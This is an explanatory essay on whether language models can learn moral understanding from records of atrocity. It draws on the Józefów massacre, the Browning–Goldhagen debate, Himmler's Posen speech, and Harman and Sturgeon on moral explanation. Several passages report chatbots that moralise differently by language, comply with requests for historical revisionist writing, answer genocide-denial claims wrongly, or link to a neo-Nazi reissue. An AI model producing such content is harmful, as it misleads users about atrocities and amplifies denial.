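# Can a machine learn moral lessons from records of human atrocity, and what would count as moral understanding?

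## What the question asks and how a language model reads the record

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from an enormous collection of text to continue a piece of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. The text they learn from includes much of what people have written about massacre, slavery and genocide. Together, these orders, excuses, testimony, trial files, histories and commentary make up the atrocity record. People often hope to learn moral lessons from it, meaning general conclusions, drawn from particular events, about how to judge or act. Whether a machine can do the same is a question for philosophers as much as for engineers, because people disagree about what counts as having learned such a lesson.

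In September 1941, German forces shot around 33,000 Jews at Babyn Yar, a ravine in Kyiv. Anyone who asks a current chatbot why this was wrong can expect a competent answer: the victims had harmed nobody, the killers picked them out for being Jews and shot children along with their parents, and no military aim could have excused it. A history teacher would give that answer full marks, but it is harder to say what, if anything, it shows about the chatbot's moral understanding.

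### Four things a correct answer might show

The answer might show only that the system can predict moral talk, meaning that it can produce what people usually say about cruelty. Such a system could finish a memorial speech and nobody in the audience would notice the join. But its judgments may shift when only the language of the question changes. Makhortykh, Vziatysheva and Sydorova (2026), in *High-Risk Memories?*, found something like this in chatbots of September 2023. They put 74 questions about wartime atrocities in Ukraine to ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Google's Bard, in English, Ukrainian and Russian. Bard liked to close with a lesson about remembering the event so that nothing like it happens again. On particular massacres of Poles it moralised in over 80% of its English answers, and about a quarter as often in Russian. Bing Chat used moral language in more than 60% of its Ukrainian answers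 about atrocities against Ukrainians and in none of its English ones. The dead were the same people in every language. (The team asked each question only once, so chance may account for some of the swing, and all three products have changed greatly since.)

A UCLA laboratory calls this register "Holocaust vibe". In *AI and The Future of Holocaust Research & Memory* (2026), Lee, Ehrenreich and colleagues at the laboratory describe answers full of worn metaphors, tidy morals and misplaced hope, and conclude that the models don't understand the events. The stock phrases alone don't prove that, since people at memorial services use them too.

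Recognition is a different ability, that of correctly telling which acts are cruel or wrong, including unfamiliar ones. A system with this ability can identify an order to "resettle" a ghetto as a crime, even though its wording is bland. But when asked why it is a crime, the same system may give a reason that would equally condemn a flood evacuation, such as that people had to leave their homes.

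To do better, a model would need moral understanding, which means grasping why an act is wrong well enough to explain it and apply the reasons to new cases. Someone who understands what was wrong at Babyn Yar can also recognize the wrong in Ukraine in 1932 and 1933, when the Soviet state barred starving people from leaving the famine districts and many died of hunger. Understanding need not change what anyone does, since an official could agree with the whole argument and still sign an order for such an act.

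That official lacks moral concern, which is a standing disposition to care about what happens to others for their own sake, and to notice and act accordingly. A railway clerk who has it will notice that the trains on the timetable go out full and come back empty, and will stop treating the timetable as a scheduling problem. But concern can rest on false beliefs. Propagandists for massacre have often appealed to it by telling people that their children were in danger. So a system could have some concern but poor recognition, or good understanding but no concern, and any of these systems might produce the same paragraph about Babyn Yar.

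### Rules or examples

Philosophers and engineers were arguing about how to put morality into machines well before chatbots. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's book *Moral Machines* (2009) describes the options in terms that the field of machine ethics still uses. In a top-down approach, the builders write an ethical theory or rules, and the program applies them. In a bottom-up approach, the program starts from examples or simulated evolution and has to find the pattern itself. Hybrid approaches combine the two.

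Wallach and Allen doubted that top-down rules could work alone. A machine that took utilitarianism literally would have to trace the consequences of each option for everyone affected, which they judged unworkable in real time. They also suspected that human moral intuitions are too tangled to reduce to one consistent set of laws. The reviewer of their book *Moral Machines* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* thought they had given up too early. Two computer scientists, Pereira and Saptawijaya, had already programmed the principle of double effect (roughly, that a harm may be permissible as a foreseen side effect even if the same harm would be impermissible as a means). Their program also gave reasons for its choices that a person could follow, which is an advantage of rules.

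A more practical problem for the bottom-up approach was where to get the examples. Delphi, a later system that *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) treats as the prime example, learned from 1.7 million human annotations of everyday conduct. That is a lot of labelling, but it is tiny compared with what people have written about right and wrong without being asked.

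### How prediction works

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that takes a sequence of words and assigns a probability to each possible next word. In its example, after "So long and thanks for", "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" has 0.33. To write, the model draws a word from these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to make these predictions from a very large collection of text. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct next word is already in it.

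Suppose a language model is given the passage "At dawn the company shot the people of the village. It was" and, for simplicity, has only four words to choose from to continue it. The numbers here are invented.

| Next word | Before | After training on a survivor's account, which continues "murder" | After training on the commander's report, which continues "necessary" |
|---|---|---|---|
| over | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
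| cold | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| murder | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| necessary | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

Training scores each prediction with a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. In the survivor's account, the model gave that word, "murder", a probability of 0.10, so the penalty is −ln 0.10, or about 2.30. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to make "murder" more likely in this spot and the other words less likely. If the probability of "murder" rises to 0.19, the penalty falls to about 1.66. Real training takes a great many steps, each far smaller than this one. The penalty for the commander's report also falls from 2.30 to 1.66, because the calculation does not take into account whether the writer was telling the truth.

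Earlier words usually show who is writing, so with enough documents the model learns to use them instead of simply averaging the two, which lowers the penalty. After a letterhead and a file number, "necessary" becomes more likely; after "my mother told me to hide", "murder" does. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, conclude that a good predictor has to model the people in and behind a text, including what they believe and want. Their example is a story about a man who gives a former colleague a lukewarm reference because he wants the same job. Predicting the report from the village likewise requires modeling what the man who wrote it believed and wanted. A model that had learned only the survivors' side would be bad at predicting the killers' papers, and pretraining would correct it.

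A model can improve its predictions by learning something that looks more like insight, which is what a euphemism meant. A trial file may contain an order to "resettle" a district and, forty pages later, a witness's description of a mass grave. A model that has learned that "resettle" meant "kill" in such orders will predict the testimony better, but disapproving of the killing would not improve its predictions further.

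This kind of learning revived the bottom-up approach because it supplies many moral examples, embedded in stories, arguments and verdicts. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that models learn values along with knowledge because the writing they learn from mixes the two. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews studies that found moral distinctions in models that had no explicit moral teaching.

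It is not entirely clear what language models learn about morality from text. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) gave 14 small and medium-sized open models phrases such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" and compared the probabilities of "justified" and "wrong". They then looked for the attention heads (components that bring in information from earlier words) that move the answer. The same heads affected the answers about theft, bad manners and careless risk-taking, both in models that had only been pretrained and in models with further training. So these models seem to have learned from text a general sense of better and worse conduct, with few components used only for morality. They could still tell moral questions from questions of manners or prudence. When asked which kind of matter a phrase concerned,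 they favoured the human annotators' answer 81 to 92% of the time. But many of the internal features that had looked moral were mostly responding to the word "morally".

### What post-training adds

A model fresh from pretraining will continue a killer's memo as readily as a sermon. Post-training then shapes how it answers and behaves, through examples, ratings or written principles. Developers first show it instructions paired with suitable responses. They then adjust it so that helpful and accurate answers become more likely and harmful ones less so. Some also write a constitution, a document of principles for the model's character. The lecture *An Introduction to Character Training*, from the RLHF Book, stresses that developers draw principles from this document when they generate training data, but that it does not guarantee how the finished model behaves. Developers have therefore brought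 rules back alongside the examples, which makes today's chatbots hybrids of a sort that Wallach and Allen would recognise.

Marks and colleagues suggest that post-training mostly selects and refines one character, the Assistant, from the many the model can already simulate. They are unsure how complete this account is. If it is roughly right, the model's answer about Babyn Yar is what the Assistant would say, and the model can still simulate the author of the killing order. An early column in Communications of the ACM expressed this suspicion more rudely, calling ChatGPT's safeguards "lipstick on an amoral pig".

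It is easy to get a language model to write in the other voices. Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, collected 500 contested events, each with a factual account and a documented revisionist one, and had five medium-sized models write about them in formats such as museum labels, news articles and speeches. Under neutral requests, between 11 and 32% of the responses failed to side with the factual account. When the request was for the revisionist version, the figure rose to between 81 and 97%. This higher figure measures compliance, and a human ghostwriter who did as asked would score just as badly.

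How far a model complies also depends on who made it. In January, the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, announced that it had tested six models on antisemitic and extremist material (ADL, 2026). Testers asked for, among other things, talking points supporting an article that denied the Holocaust, and models did well if they refused and explained why. Scores ranged from 80 out of 100 for Claude to 21 for Grok, according to JNS's *Early enough to stop artificial intelligence from having social media's Jew-hatred problem*. Developers train their models on much of the same public web, so post-training probably explains much of the gap, though the test could not separate its effects from those of pretraining.

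### Who wrote the record

"Training data is an archive," writes the historian Lorna Waddington, and like any archive it reflects what somebody thought worth keeping. In *The Presence of Absence*, Waddington (2026) works with the part that perpetrators left. Officials, officers and propagandists wrote these documents for colleagues or the public, without intending them as evidence. Some were later reused in other settings. The Hossbach Memorandum, the minutes of a 1937 meeting at which Hitler laid out plans for war, became an exhibit at Nuremberg, then a page on a Yale website and a staple of undergraduate teaching. A model's training data can include the same sentences in each setting, with quite different text around them.

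Victims wrote diaries and letters, and survivors gave testimony, often decades later. In *Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems*, Kozlovski and Makhortykh (2025) cite the view of Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial, that testimony can restore the humanity of the victims in a way that the perpetrators' documents hardly can. For example, testimony can describe what a person was like when a deportation list gives a name and a number.

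Courts contributed indictments, transcripts and judgments to the record, but courts decide narrower questions than a moralist would ask. The tribunal for the Khmer Rouge found genocide against Cambodia's Vietnamese and Cham minorities, but most of the regime's victims were ethnic Khmers, whose deaths did not legally count as genocide. The Rwanda tribunal convicted Théoneste Bagosora, whom many regard as the mastermind of the 1994 genocide, of genocide but not of conspiracy to commit it. People who deny that anyone planned the killing have relied heavily on that distinction. In *From prosthetic memory to prosthetic denial* (2025), Ulloa, Zucker and colleagues asked five models about the conspiracy charge, and most of the answers were wrong.

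Historians and museums try to organize the historical record, and deniers write against them, often in the same format. Around 2000 the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum had to expand its website because searches for whether the Holocaust really happened were leading people to denial sites. More recently, when Waddington was checking the date of *Der Giftpilz*, an antisemitic children's book from 1938, ChatGPT offered a link to what it described as a scholarly resource. The link led to a neo-Nazi reissue that honored the book's publisher as a martyr.

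When there are few sources, bad ones can have more influence on a model's answers. Ulloa and colleagues tested the models with common denialist claims about four genocides, in English and in a second language for each case. Of 370 answers, 37 were wrong, and 18 of those were to questions in Khmer, which accounts for about 0.12% of web content, compared with 20% for English. Some of the wrong answers blamed the Vietnamese for the Cambodian genocide or described the Khmer Rouge as patriots who had made minor mistakes, which is close to how the Khmer Rouge described themselves. The models were from 2024, and one could barely handle Khmer.

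Much of the record never reaches a model. Lee and colleagues point out that major libraries have typically put less than 10% of their holdings online, and archives and museums even less. Developers then filter the material that is online. C4, a collection of English web text, leaves out sentences that contain offensive words from a blocklist, according to Wollowski (2025) in *Large Language Models*. Such a filter can remove slurs from racist pamphlets, but it can also remove a survivor's sentence that quotes a slur and identifies who shouted it.

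## What lessons an atrocity record holds, and whether facts can teach them

Even with a complete record of an atrocity, readers would have to work out its lessons for themselves. People who have read the same files about a massacre have drawn opposite conclusions, and some of the killers drew their own conclusions too.

### Kinds of lesson

A causal lesson is about how atrocities happen, for example that ordinary people will kill if the people beside them are killing. Evidence can count for or against it, as with any claim in history or psychology. It has no moral content by itself, and someone planning a massacre could use it. A normative lesson is about what nobody may do, whatever their orders or circumstances, such as shooting children to clear a village.

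A practical lesson is advice about what to do and when, for example that one should refuse the first order because the second will be harder to refuse. This advice depends on a causal claim (that refusing gets harder) and a normative one (that the order should be refused), and either could be wrong. Some readers also draw the lesson that they might have done the same in that situation. This is a factual claim, although nobody can test it and nearly everyone would prefer it to be false.

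One sentence often serves several of these purposes. "This is where hate can lead" is a causal claim about hatred, which the record supports only in part, but teachers also use it as a moral.

### Michael Marrus's warning

The Canadian historian Michael Marrus studied the Holocaust for decades and grew suspicious of most lessons people draw from it. In *Lessons of the Holocaust*, Marrus (2016) goes through early, Jewish, Israeli and universal lessons and ends with his own advice to "beware of lessons". He argues that history is a matter of interpretation, and that anyone who looks hard enough at the evidence can find the lesson they want. One of his examples is Joe Wurzelbacher, a former plumber who ran for Congress in Ohio in 2012 and claimed in a video that gun control had stopped Europe's Jews from defending themselves.

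Marrus also objects to respectable lessons, such as the idea that the Holocaust teaches tolerance. Prejudice is very common and genocide is rare, so intolerance alone explains little. A school that teaches otherwise misleads its pupils about how genocide happens. He thinks educators should first get the history right.

The Auschwitz museum fits his suspicion quite well. The American philosopher Lawrence Blum visited it in 1989, as Poland's communist government was crumbling, and again in 2003. Blum (2004) writes in *The Poles, the Jews and the Holocaust* that the displays on his first visit centred on Polish suffering and resistance. They gave the impression that rescuing Jews had been almost a national project, and visitors who did not already know about the genocide of the Jews would not have learned of it there. By 2003 the guides presented that genocide as the site's central crime, although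 the suitcases in the display cases had been there on both visits.

Graham Forst, who helped run a Holocaust symposium in Vancouver for 35 years, found Marrus's book frustrating. In a review for the Jewish Independent, he asked why anyone should care about getting the Holocaust right if it has nothing to teach. Marrus does write that studying it makes people wiser and more mature, but he never explains how, and Forst is right that this looks like a lesson Marrus doesn't admit to drawing. Marrus also has to apply some standard of evidence to dismiss the gun-control lesson as absurd, and a better lesson might meet that standard. His argument is strong against people who choose a lesson before they study the history, but much weaker against people who are willing to give up their lesson if the evidence contradicts it.

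Some educators share his worry. Paul Salmons Associates' *Beyond 'moral lessons'* describes a classroom activity that Salmons developed at University College London. Students first explain why they think the killers, the rescuers and everyone else acted as they did. Typically they think that the killers were psychopaths or would have been killed for refusing, that the rescuers were noble, and that the rest were ignorant or afraid. Then they read case studies of real people and place each one on a line along the classroom wall. The cases include antisemites who risked their lives to save Jews, and people with enlightened views who did nothing. In one Austrian village, people deported the relatives of their Roma blacksmith but kept the blacksmith because they needed his skills. Salmons concludes that people can be complicit in genocide without hating anyone.

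That is a causal lesson, and the students learn it by giving up a simpler one. Salmons also points out that European schools were teaching kindness and the golden rule long before the Holocaust. This is good evidence that teaching the normative lesson is not enough, but it doesn't show that the lesson is false or how much worse people might have behaved without it.

Even the causal lessons are easy to get wrong. Blum's undergraduates read survivors' memoirs and kept concluding that the survivors had controlled their own fate, for instance by offering useful skills to the SS. Primo Levi, whose memoir of Auschwitz they read, makes clear that far more people with the same skills and character had died. Almost every camp memoir was written by someone who lived, so a reader or machine that looks only for what these writers had in common will infer a reliable way to survive that did not exist.

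### One morning at Józefów

Reserve Police Battalion 101 had just under 500 men, most from Hamburg and too old for front-line service. The average age of the rank and file was 39. Over 60% came from the working class, and many had been dockers or truck drivers. About a quarter belonged to the Nazi Party, but all the men had grown up before the Nazis came to power. Prosecutors in Hamburg later interrogated 210 former members, and the American historian Christopher Browning used the files to reconstruct what the battalion did. *One Day in Jozefow* (Browning, 1991) describes its first massacre.

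In July 1942 the battalion received orders to round up the roughly 1,800 Jews of Józefów, a village in the Lublin district of occupied Poland. The young men were to go to a labour camp. The policemen were to shoot the rest, about 1,500 women, children and old people. When the commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, told his officers about the orders on 12 July, a reserve lieutenant who owned a lumber business said he could not take part in shooting unarmed women and children. He got the job of escorting the workers to Lublin instead.

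Trapp told the men at daybreak on the 13th, in a choking voice and with tears in his eyes. He said he did not like the orders either, but that they came from above, and that it might help to remember the bombs falling on women and children in Germany. Then he offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. After a pause, one man stepped forward. His captain began to berate him, and Trapp told the captain to be quiet. Ten or twelve more men then stepped out and handed in their rifles, bringing the total to about one in forty of the battalion.

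The others searched the houses and drove people to the market place. The battalion doctor drew the outline of a body on the ground and showed the shooters where to aim. Policemen paired off with the people from each truck, walked them into the forest, made them lie down and shot them in the neck. During the day more men found ways to avoid killing. Some asked a sergeant for other duties, some stayed near the trucks and tried to look busy, and some fired past their victims on purpose. One man found that his second victim, a mother with her daughter, was a German from Kassel, and asked to stop. Someone passed round vodka. Most of the men kept shooting until dusk and lost count of the people they had killed. Trapp spent the day in the village, weeping, and no witness remembered seeing him in the forest.

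Those who refused did not suffer much for it. The lieutenant told Trapp that he would take no part in future actions against Jews unless explicitly ordered to. Trapp protected him, and the lieutenant was promoted after being recalled to Hamburg in November. Another man got extra guard duty and no promotion, and his officers regarded him as "no man". The later killings were easier for the men who had shot all day. By the end of the year the battalion had helped empty the ghettos of the northern Lublin district and had hunted down Jews who fled to the forests. Men who had stood in the cordon while others forced people onto the trains to Treblinka felt almost no responsibility for the deportations.

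The sentences given to members of the battalion would mislead anyone who used them to judge the gravity of its crimes, because the lesser crimes drew the heavier sentences. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, only four members faced trial in the immediate postwar years. They were tried in Poland for killing 78 Poles in the town of Talcyn, and two were sentenced to death. A Hamburg court tried fourteen more in 1967. Only five went to prison, with terms of five to eight years that were then shortened on appeal.

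### Two historians and one set of files

In 1990 Browning predicted that historians who read the same interrogations would agree on little beyond a bare minimum of facts. Six years later the American political scientist Daniel Goldhagen, who had used many of the same files, published *Hitler's Willing Executioners*. *The “Willing Executioners”/“Ordinary Men” Debate* (Goldhagen, Browning and Wieseltier, 1996) contains the addresses the two men gave at the Holocaust museum in Washington that April. They agreed that very many ordinary Germans took part in the killing and that most did so without compulsion, but they disagreed about why they did it.

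Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) considers the usual explanations and finds each inadequate for this battalion. Nobody had selected these men for murder; if anything, they were the men left over after others had been chosen. Combat had not brutalised them, since most had never fired at an enemy. Fear of punishment explains little after Trapp's offer, and in forty-five years of trials no defendant had been able to document a case in which refusing to kill unarmed civilians brought dire punishment. Browning also read the surviving training pamphlets. The most thorough one on race, which ended by urging readers to have more children, came out in 1943, when the battalion had already killed most of its victims.

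Browning's main remaining explanation was conformity, in a war and a culture that had already excluded Jews from the people to whom one owes anything. A man who stepped out left the killing to his comrades and seemed to reproach them for doing it. Most refusers therefore said that they were too weak to kill, which did not challenge the idea that killing was a sign of strength. Browning found a partial parallel in Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which a supposed scientist told volunteers to give an actor electric shocks that they believed were real. About two-thirds continued to the highest shock in the standard version, but only 30% did when they had to force the victim's hand onto the plate. When other supposed volunteers rebelled, 90% of the real volunteers also refused to continue. The first man to step forward at Józefów may have had a similar effect on the next dozen, though Trapp's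 rebuke to the captain may have mattered as much.

Goldhagen thought that the men killed because they believed it was right. One of them testified that so many had volunteered for firing squads that some had to stay behind. Others ordered copies of photographs of the killings as keepsakes. His most striking evidence from outside the battalion is a death march that left the Helmbrechts camp in the last month of the war. On the second day, one of Himmler's adjutants ordered the guards to stop killing Jews. Over three weeks they still killed 275 of the 580 Jewish women, and none of the roughly 600 other prisoners. Goldhagen argued that only a murderous antisemitism shared by most Germans could explain such things. He considered theories of peer pressure an insult to both killers and victims, because they treat the killers as people with no views about what they were doing.

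Much of the disagreement between Goldhagen and Browning is about which testimony to believe. Goldhagen rejected any testimony that excused the speaker unless other evidence confirmed it. He argued that accepting it would be like writing a history of crime from what criminals tell the police. Browning replied that this rule removes nearly every sign of reluctance, so the remaining evidence is bound to make the killers look eager. He cited a policeman who told investigators in 1964 that he remembered only some minor deportations. Two days later the man came back uninvited, saying he wanted to unburden his conscience. He described shooting at Józefów until his fourth victim, whom he missed on purpose before running into the woods to vomit. Browning finds this kind of detail plausible, but a good liar also supplies detail, so plausibility is a weak test.

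Browning has better evidence from Oswald Rufeisen, a witness with no reason to excuse anyone. Rufeisen, a Jew passing as a Pole, worked for eight months as an interpreter at a German police post in Mir, in Belorussia. Three of the thirteen Germans there never went on expeditions against Jews, and nobody seemed to bother them about it. The second in command was an enthusiastic sadist, but others seemed to find the killing of Jews "dirty" and preferred not to discuss it. Other evidence suggests that hatred of Jews was not necessary for the men to kill. In January 1943, some of Battalion 101's men were about to go to the cinema when they heard that Poles had shot a German policeman. They went to the village of Niezdów instead, shot twelve to fifteen elderly Poles, mostly women, burned the village down and went back to the cinema.

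Goldhagen's claim that the killers were nearly all of one mind does not survive this very well. But the Helmbrechts guards are hard to explain by conformity or obedience, and the interrogations cannot show how many of the other shooters approved. The interrogators hardly asked about antisemitism and the policemen did not bring it up. In 1991 Browning himself refused to read anything into this, on the ground that "silence is still silence". (He was bolder in 1996 about fourteen young men from Luxembourg who served in the battalion. Two of them later published accounts that listed every act of defiance they could claim and never mentioned Jews, from which he inferred that the Luxembourgers had shot people like everyone else.)

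Neither man disputed that the killing was wrong, but they disagreed about its causes, so their readers will draw different practical lessons. Goldhagen's reader will worry most about what a society teaches people to believe about a minority, while Browning's will worry about any group that punishes dissent. The disagreement also affects what readers learn about themselves. Browning complained that Goldhagen, in 600 pages, never once thought to ask what he would have done in the killers' place. Browning ends his own book by asking what group of men could not become killers in such circumstances if these men could. He also insists that, because some men refused, the rest cannot be excused by saying that anyone would have done it.

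A language model trained on both historians can continue a page by either in that historian's manner. Its training gives it little reason to decide between them unless the contents of some other document depend on which of them is right, as those of Rufeisen's testimony do.

### Himmler's own lesson

Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, gave a speech to its generals at Posen on 4 October 1943. The Nuremberg prosecutors obtained the typescript, and a recording survives. In it, he spoke openly of exterminating the Jews and told the generals what lesson he thought they should take from it. He said they knew what it was like to see hundreds of corpses lying together, and that enduring this while remaining decent had made them hard. He called it a glorious chapter that nobody would ever write.

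In the *Speech to the SS-Gruppenführer at Posen*, Himmler (1943) also said explicitly that an SS man must be honest, decent and loyal to "members of our own blood and to nobody else". He regretted the deaths of Soviet prisoners in 1941 only because Germany had lost their labour. He said that if an officer objected that digging an anti-tank ditch would kill the women and children doing the work, he would call that officer a murderer of his own blood, because German soldiers would die without the ditch.

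Himmler's lesson has everything people expect from a moral lesson: a hard experience, a virtue learned from it and a duty to pass it on. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett later used Himmler as his example of a man with a conscience and a terrible morality. Part of the lesson rests on falsehoods, such as the claim that Jews were waging war on Germany, and a better record could correct those. But "to nobody else" is a rule about who matters, and no document could refute it in the same way.

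Blum points out that Himmler's subordinates Adolf Eichmann, who organised deportations, and Rudolf Höss, who commanded Auschwitz, knew in great detail how the Nazis killed people and how many they killed. Their testimonies gave Blum the sense that they had entirely failed to grasp the moral reality of what they were doing, and he would not say that such a person had understood the Holocaust.

### The argument from Hume

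In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the Scottish philosopher David Hume remarked that writers on morals slide from sentences about what is the case to sentences about what ought to be, without explaining how the second could follow from the first. Applied to the atrocity record, his remark gives this argument:

1. The record consists of statements about what people did and said.
2. No such statements entail that anything is wrong.
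3. From the record alone, a learner can get only what its statements entail.
4. So no learner gets from the record alone the lesson that the killing was wrong.

People who use the argument often leave out the third line, but the conclusion does not follow without it.

The first premise looks false because the record is full of moral statements. Survivors call the shootings murder. One policeman from Józefów told his interrogators that he had been cowardly. Much testimony uses words such as "cruel", which both describe and condemn. A defender of the argument can reply that these documents show only that someone made a moral judgment, just as the Posen typescript shows that Himmler made his. A learner that took every moral sentence at face value would have to agree with both the survivors and Himmler. To side with the survivors, it needs some view of whom to trust about right and wrong. Checking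 who was accurate about the facts would give it reason to distrust propagandists, but not an official who kept accurate lists of the people he deported.

The second premise is about logic, and philosophers have found ways around it. Arthur Prior pointed out in 1960 that a factual statement always entails an "either/or" statement with a moral claim in it. If the battalion shot 1,500 people, then either it shot 1,500 people or everyone ought to pay their debts. The inference is valid, but it gives no reason to believe that everyone ought to pay their debts. John Searle made a more serious attempt in 1964. He argued that someone who says "I promise to pay you" in the right circumstances has made a promise, is therefore under an obligation, and so ought to pay. But German policemen had sworn loyalty to Hitler, and the same steps would lead from their oath to a duty to obey, which is roughly what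 the defendants argued in court. Searle's derivation establishes at most the duties that an institution recognises, and the policemen's institution was carrying out the killings.

Other philosophers accept the second premise but deny that it matters. They hold that wrongness is a natural fact, in the way that water is H2O. Nobody could learn that water is H2O by thinking about the word "water", but a description of H2O is still a description of water. On this view, a full account of what happened in the forest at Józefów already describes its wrongness, whether or not the reader recognizes it.

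The third premise is the weakest, because hardly anything people learn from evidence follows logically from that evidence. Browning and Goldhagen each asked what would best explain the testimony from the Hamburg interrogations, which does not entail that the men shot out of conformity or out of hatred. If learners could keep only what their evidence entails, they would also lose the causal lessons, along with most of history and physics. A defender of the argument needs to explain why the ordinary ways of learning from evidence can teach people about motives and atoms but not about wrongness.

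### Whether wrongness explains anything

Gilbert Harman offered such a reason in *The Nature of Morality* (1977). Its first chapter, *Ethics and observation*, grants that people test moral principles against cases. One such principle is that it is always better for five people to live and one to die than the reverse. It gives the right answer for a doctor who can save either five accident victims or a sixth who needs all of the doctor's attention. But it also implies that a surgeon should cut up one healthy patient to give organs to five dying ones, and most people then drop the principle. Harman observes that this compares the principle only with people's feelings about cases, whereas a scientist can compare a theory with the world.

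Harman's example is a physicist who sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton." The best explanation of that thought includes an actual proton that made the trail. Now suppose you turn a corner and see some young hoodlums set fire to a cat. You see immediately that it is wrong. To explain why you thought so, Harman says, we need the burning cat, your eyesight and the moral outlook you grew up with. Adding that the act really was wrong explains nothing more. Even if the hoodlums did it because it was wrong, their belief that it was wrong explains the act. Mathematics doesn't have this problem, because physicists need numbers to explain what they observe, and nobody seems to need moral facts in that way.

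If this is correct, it repairs the argument from Hume, because a learner who goes beyond what the record entails by looking for its best explanation will never find wrongness in that explanation. Harman took seriously the possibility that there are no moral facts. The extreme form of this view implies that Hitler's extermination camps were not immoral. He admitted that this is hard to accept, but he did not think that the difficulty refuted the view. A milder form treats moral judgments as expressions of feeling or as commands, so people can still condemn the camps without claiming to describe anything.

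Nicholas Sturgeon replied in "Moral Explanations" (1985), which a handout for MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* (2009) sets out. He proposed that if a fact is irrelevant to explaining something, that thing would have happened even without the fact. By this test, Hitler's moral depravity is relevant to explaining why he ordered the extermination of the Jews. Without it he would have had to be a different man, free of the racism, paranoia and self-aggrandisement, and he would not have given the order. The wrongness of what the hoodlums did to the cat is also relevant to explaining why people objected, since nobody would have objected if they had been petting it. Sturgeon also argued that slavery in North America was worse than earlier forms in Latin America, and that this helps to explain why a large movement against slavery arose when and where it did.

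Harman could object that this changes too much. If we kept Hitler's character and orders exactly as they were and removed only the wrongness, he might say, everyone would still have condemned him. Sturgeon answers that protons fail the same test. If the physicist's background theory were badly mistaken, and such trails had nothing to do with protons, the physicist would still have "seen" one. Moral and physical facts therefore either both pass or both fail, so ethics has no special problem.

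Sturgeon thinks we have to find out case by case whether a person's judgment depends on the moral facts. Someone who dislikes children and assumes that any child having fun is up to no good would condemn the children whatever they did to the cat, so the wrongness of the act does not explain that person's verdict. Some chatbots in 2023 used moral language about a massacre when asked in some languages but not in others, and they would not do well on this test either.

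Even if Sturgeon wins the exchange, a doubt remains, because racism and paranoia seem to explain Hitler's orders without the word "depraved". Sturgeon thinks depravity consists in such traits, so mentioning them already mentions it. But Pomona College's *Reply to Harman* (2022), a set of course notes, points out that he then has to explain how anyone discovers this, which is not easy. Himmler, for example, called some of the same traits hardness. Leiter, in *Moral facts and best explanations* (2001), objects that nobody has shown that moral facts belong in the best account of the world. The philosopher Neil Sinclair argues that even people who think moral judgments only express attitudes can accept the sentence "Hitler ordered the Holocaust because he was morally depraved", so the sentence cannot settle which side is right.

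### What this means for a learner that predicts

If Harman is right, a system that keeps whatever helps it predict text has no use for wrongness. To predict whether a witness will condemn a shooting, it needs to know what happened and what the witness believes. Once it knows both, learning that the shooting really was wrong changes nothing:

P(condemns | act, beliefs, wrongness) = P(condemns | act, beliefs)

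Such a system would still learn moral principles, because it would need them to predict what the witness says. But it would learn them as facts about witnesses, much as an atheist historian of religion knows what different churches forbid.

Sturgeon could accept the equation. If wrongness consists in facts about the act, then a full description of the act already includes its wrongness, and adding it again makes no difference. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give a parallel. When a pigeon pecks at a crimson dot, the dot's crimson color is enough to explain the peck, but its redness still seems relevant. If the pigeon will peck at any red dot, someone who has noticed the redness can also predict that it will peck at a scarlet one.

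Documents rarely describe an act in full, so a general estimate of how bad an event was could be useful to a model. A model that has only an order, a headcount and a mention of a ravine might combine them into such an estimate and use it to predict the tone of the testimony and the charges in the indictment. Liga and colleagues found a general distinction between better and worse conduct in small open models, which could be an estimate of this kind.

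What the model learns could equally be an estimate of what people call bad, rather than of what is bad. In most modern writing the two agree, so accurate predictions don't show which one it has learned. They differ where a whole community was mistaken, and there the community's opinions are more useful for predicting what its members wrote. To continue the Posen speech, a model has to know what Himmler thought was decent, and knowing what is decent will not help. Knowing what is wrong might improve predictions over longer periods if Sturgeon is right about slavery and the worst institutions do tend to produce opponents. Some killers also changed their minds. Goldhagen quotes one who realised after the war that what he had believed about the Jews was a lie. But defeat, prosecution and re-education change minds too, and a model could predict many of these conversions from those alone.

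Harman's argument also assumes that evidence for a claim must be something the claim would explain. The same MIT notes give sunburn as a counterexample. Staying in the sun too long today is evidence that someone will be burnt tomorrow, although the burn won't explain why they stayed out. The inference works because people already know that too much sun burns skin. Harman likewise concedes that anyone who already accepts that causing unnecessary suffering is wrong can take the sight of the burning cat as evidence of wrongdoing.

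Pretraining exposes a model to many versions of that principle and also to Himmler's rule about blood, but gives it no reason to judge by either. Developers choose between them in post-training. Children do not get their morals from the atrocity record alone either, since someone has usually told them not to hurt people long before they hear of the massacre at Józefów.

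## Learning to recognise cruelty from text

A system might be able to pick out cruel acts without having any view about why cruelty is wrong. A good predictor could perhaps learn to do this from enough examples, but there is a philosophical argument that this is harder than it seems. It concerns words such as "cruel", which both describe an act and judge it. Philosophers call the concepts behind such words thick. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) uses "generous" and "selfish" as examples. Calling someone generous or selfish can describe whether they shared their food, and it also judges them. "Good" and "wrong" are thin because they describe almost nothing about what happened.

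### McDowell's outsider

Cruel acts have little in common that a camera could record. At Treblinka the SS put up a false railway station with a painted clock, so that people would stay calm on their way to the gas chambers. Pain is an unreliable sign of cruelty, because the painted clock was cruel without causing any, and surgery can cause a lot but usually isn't cruel.

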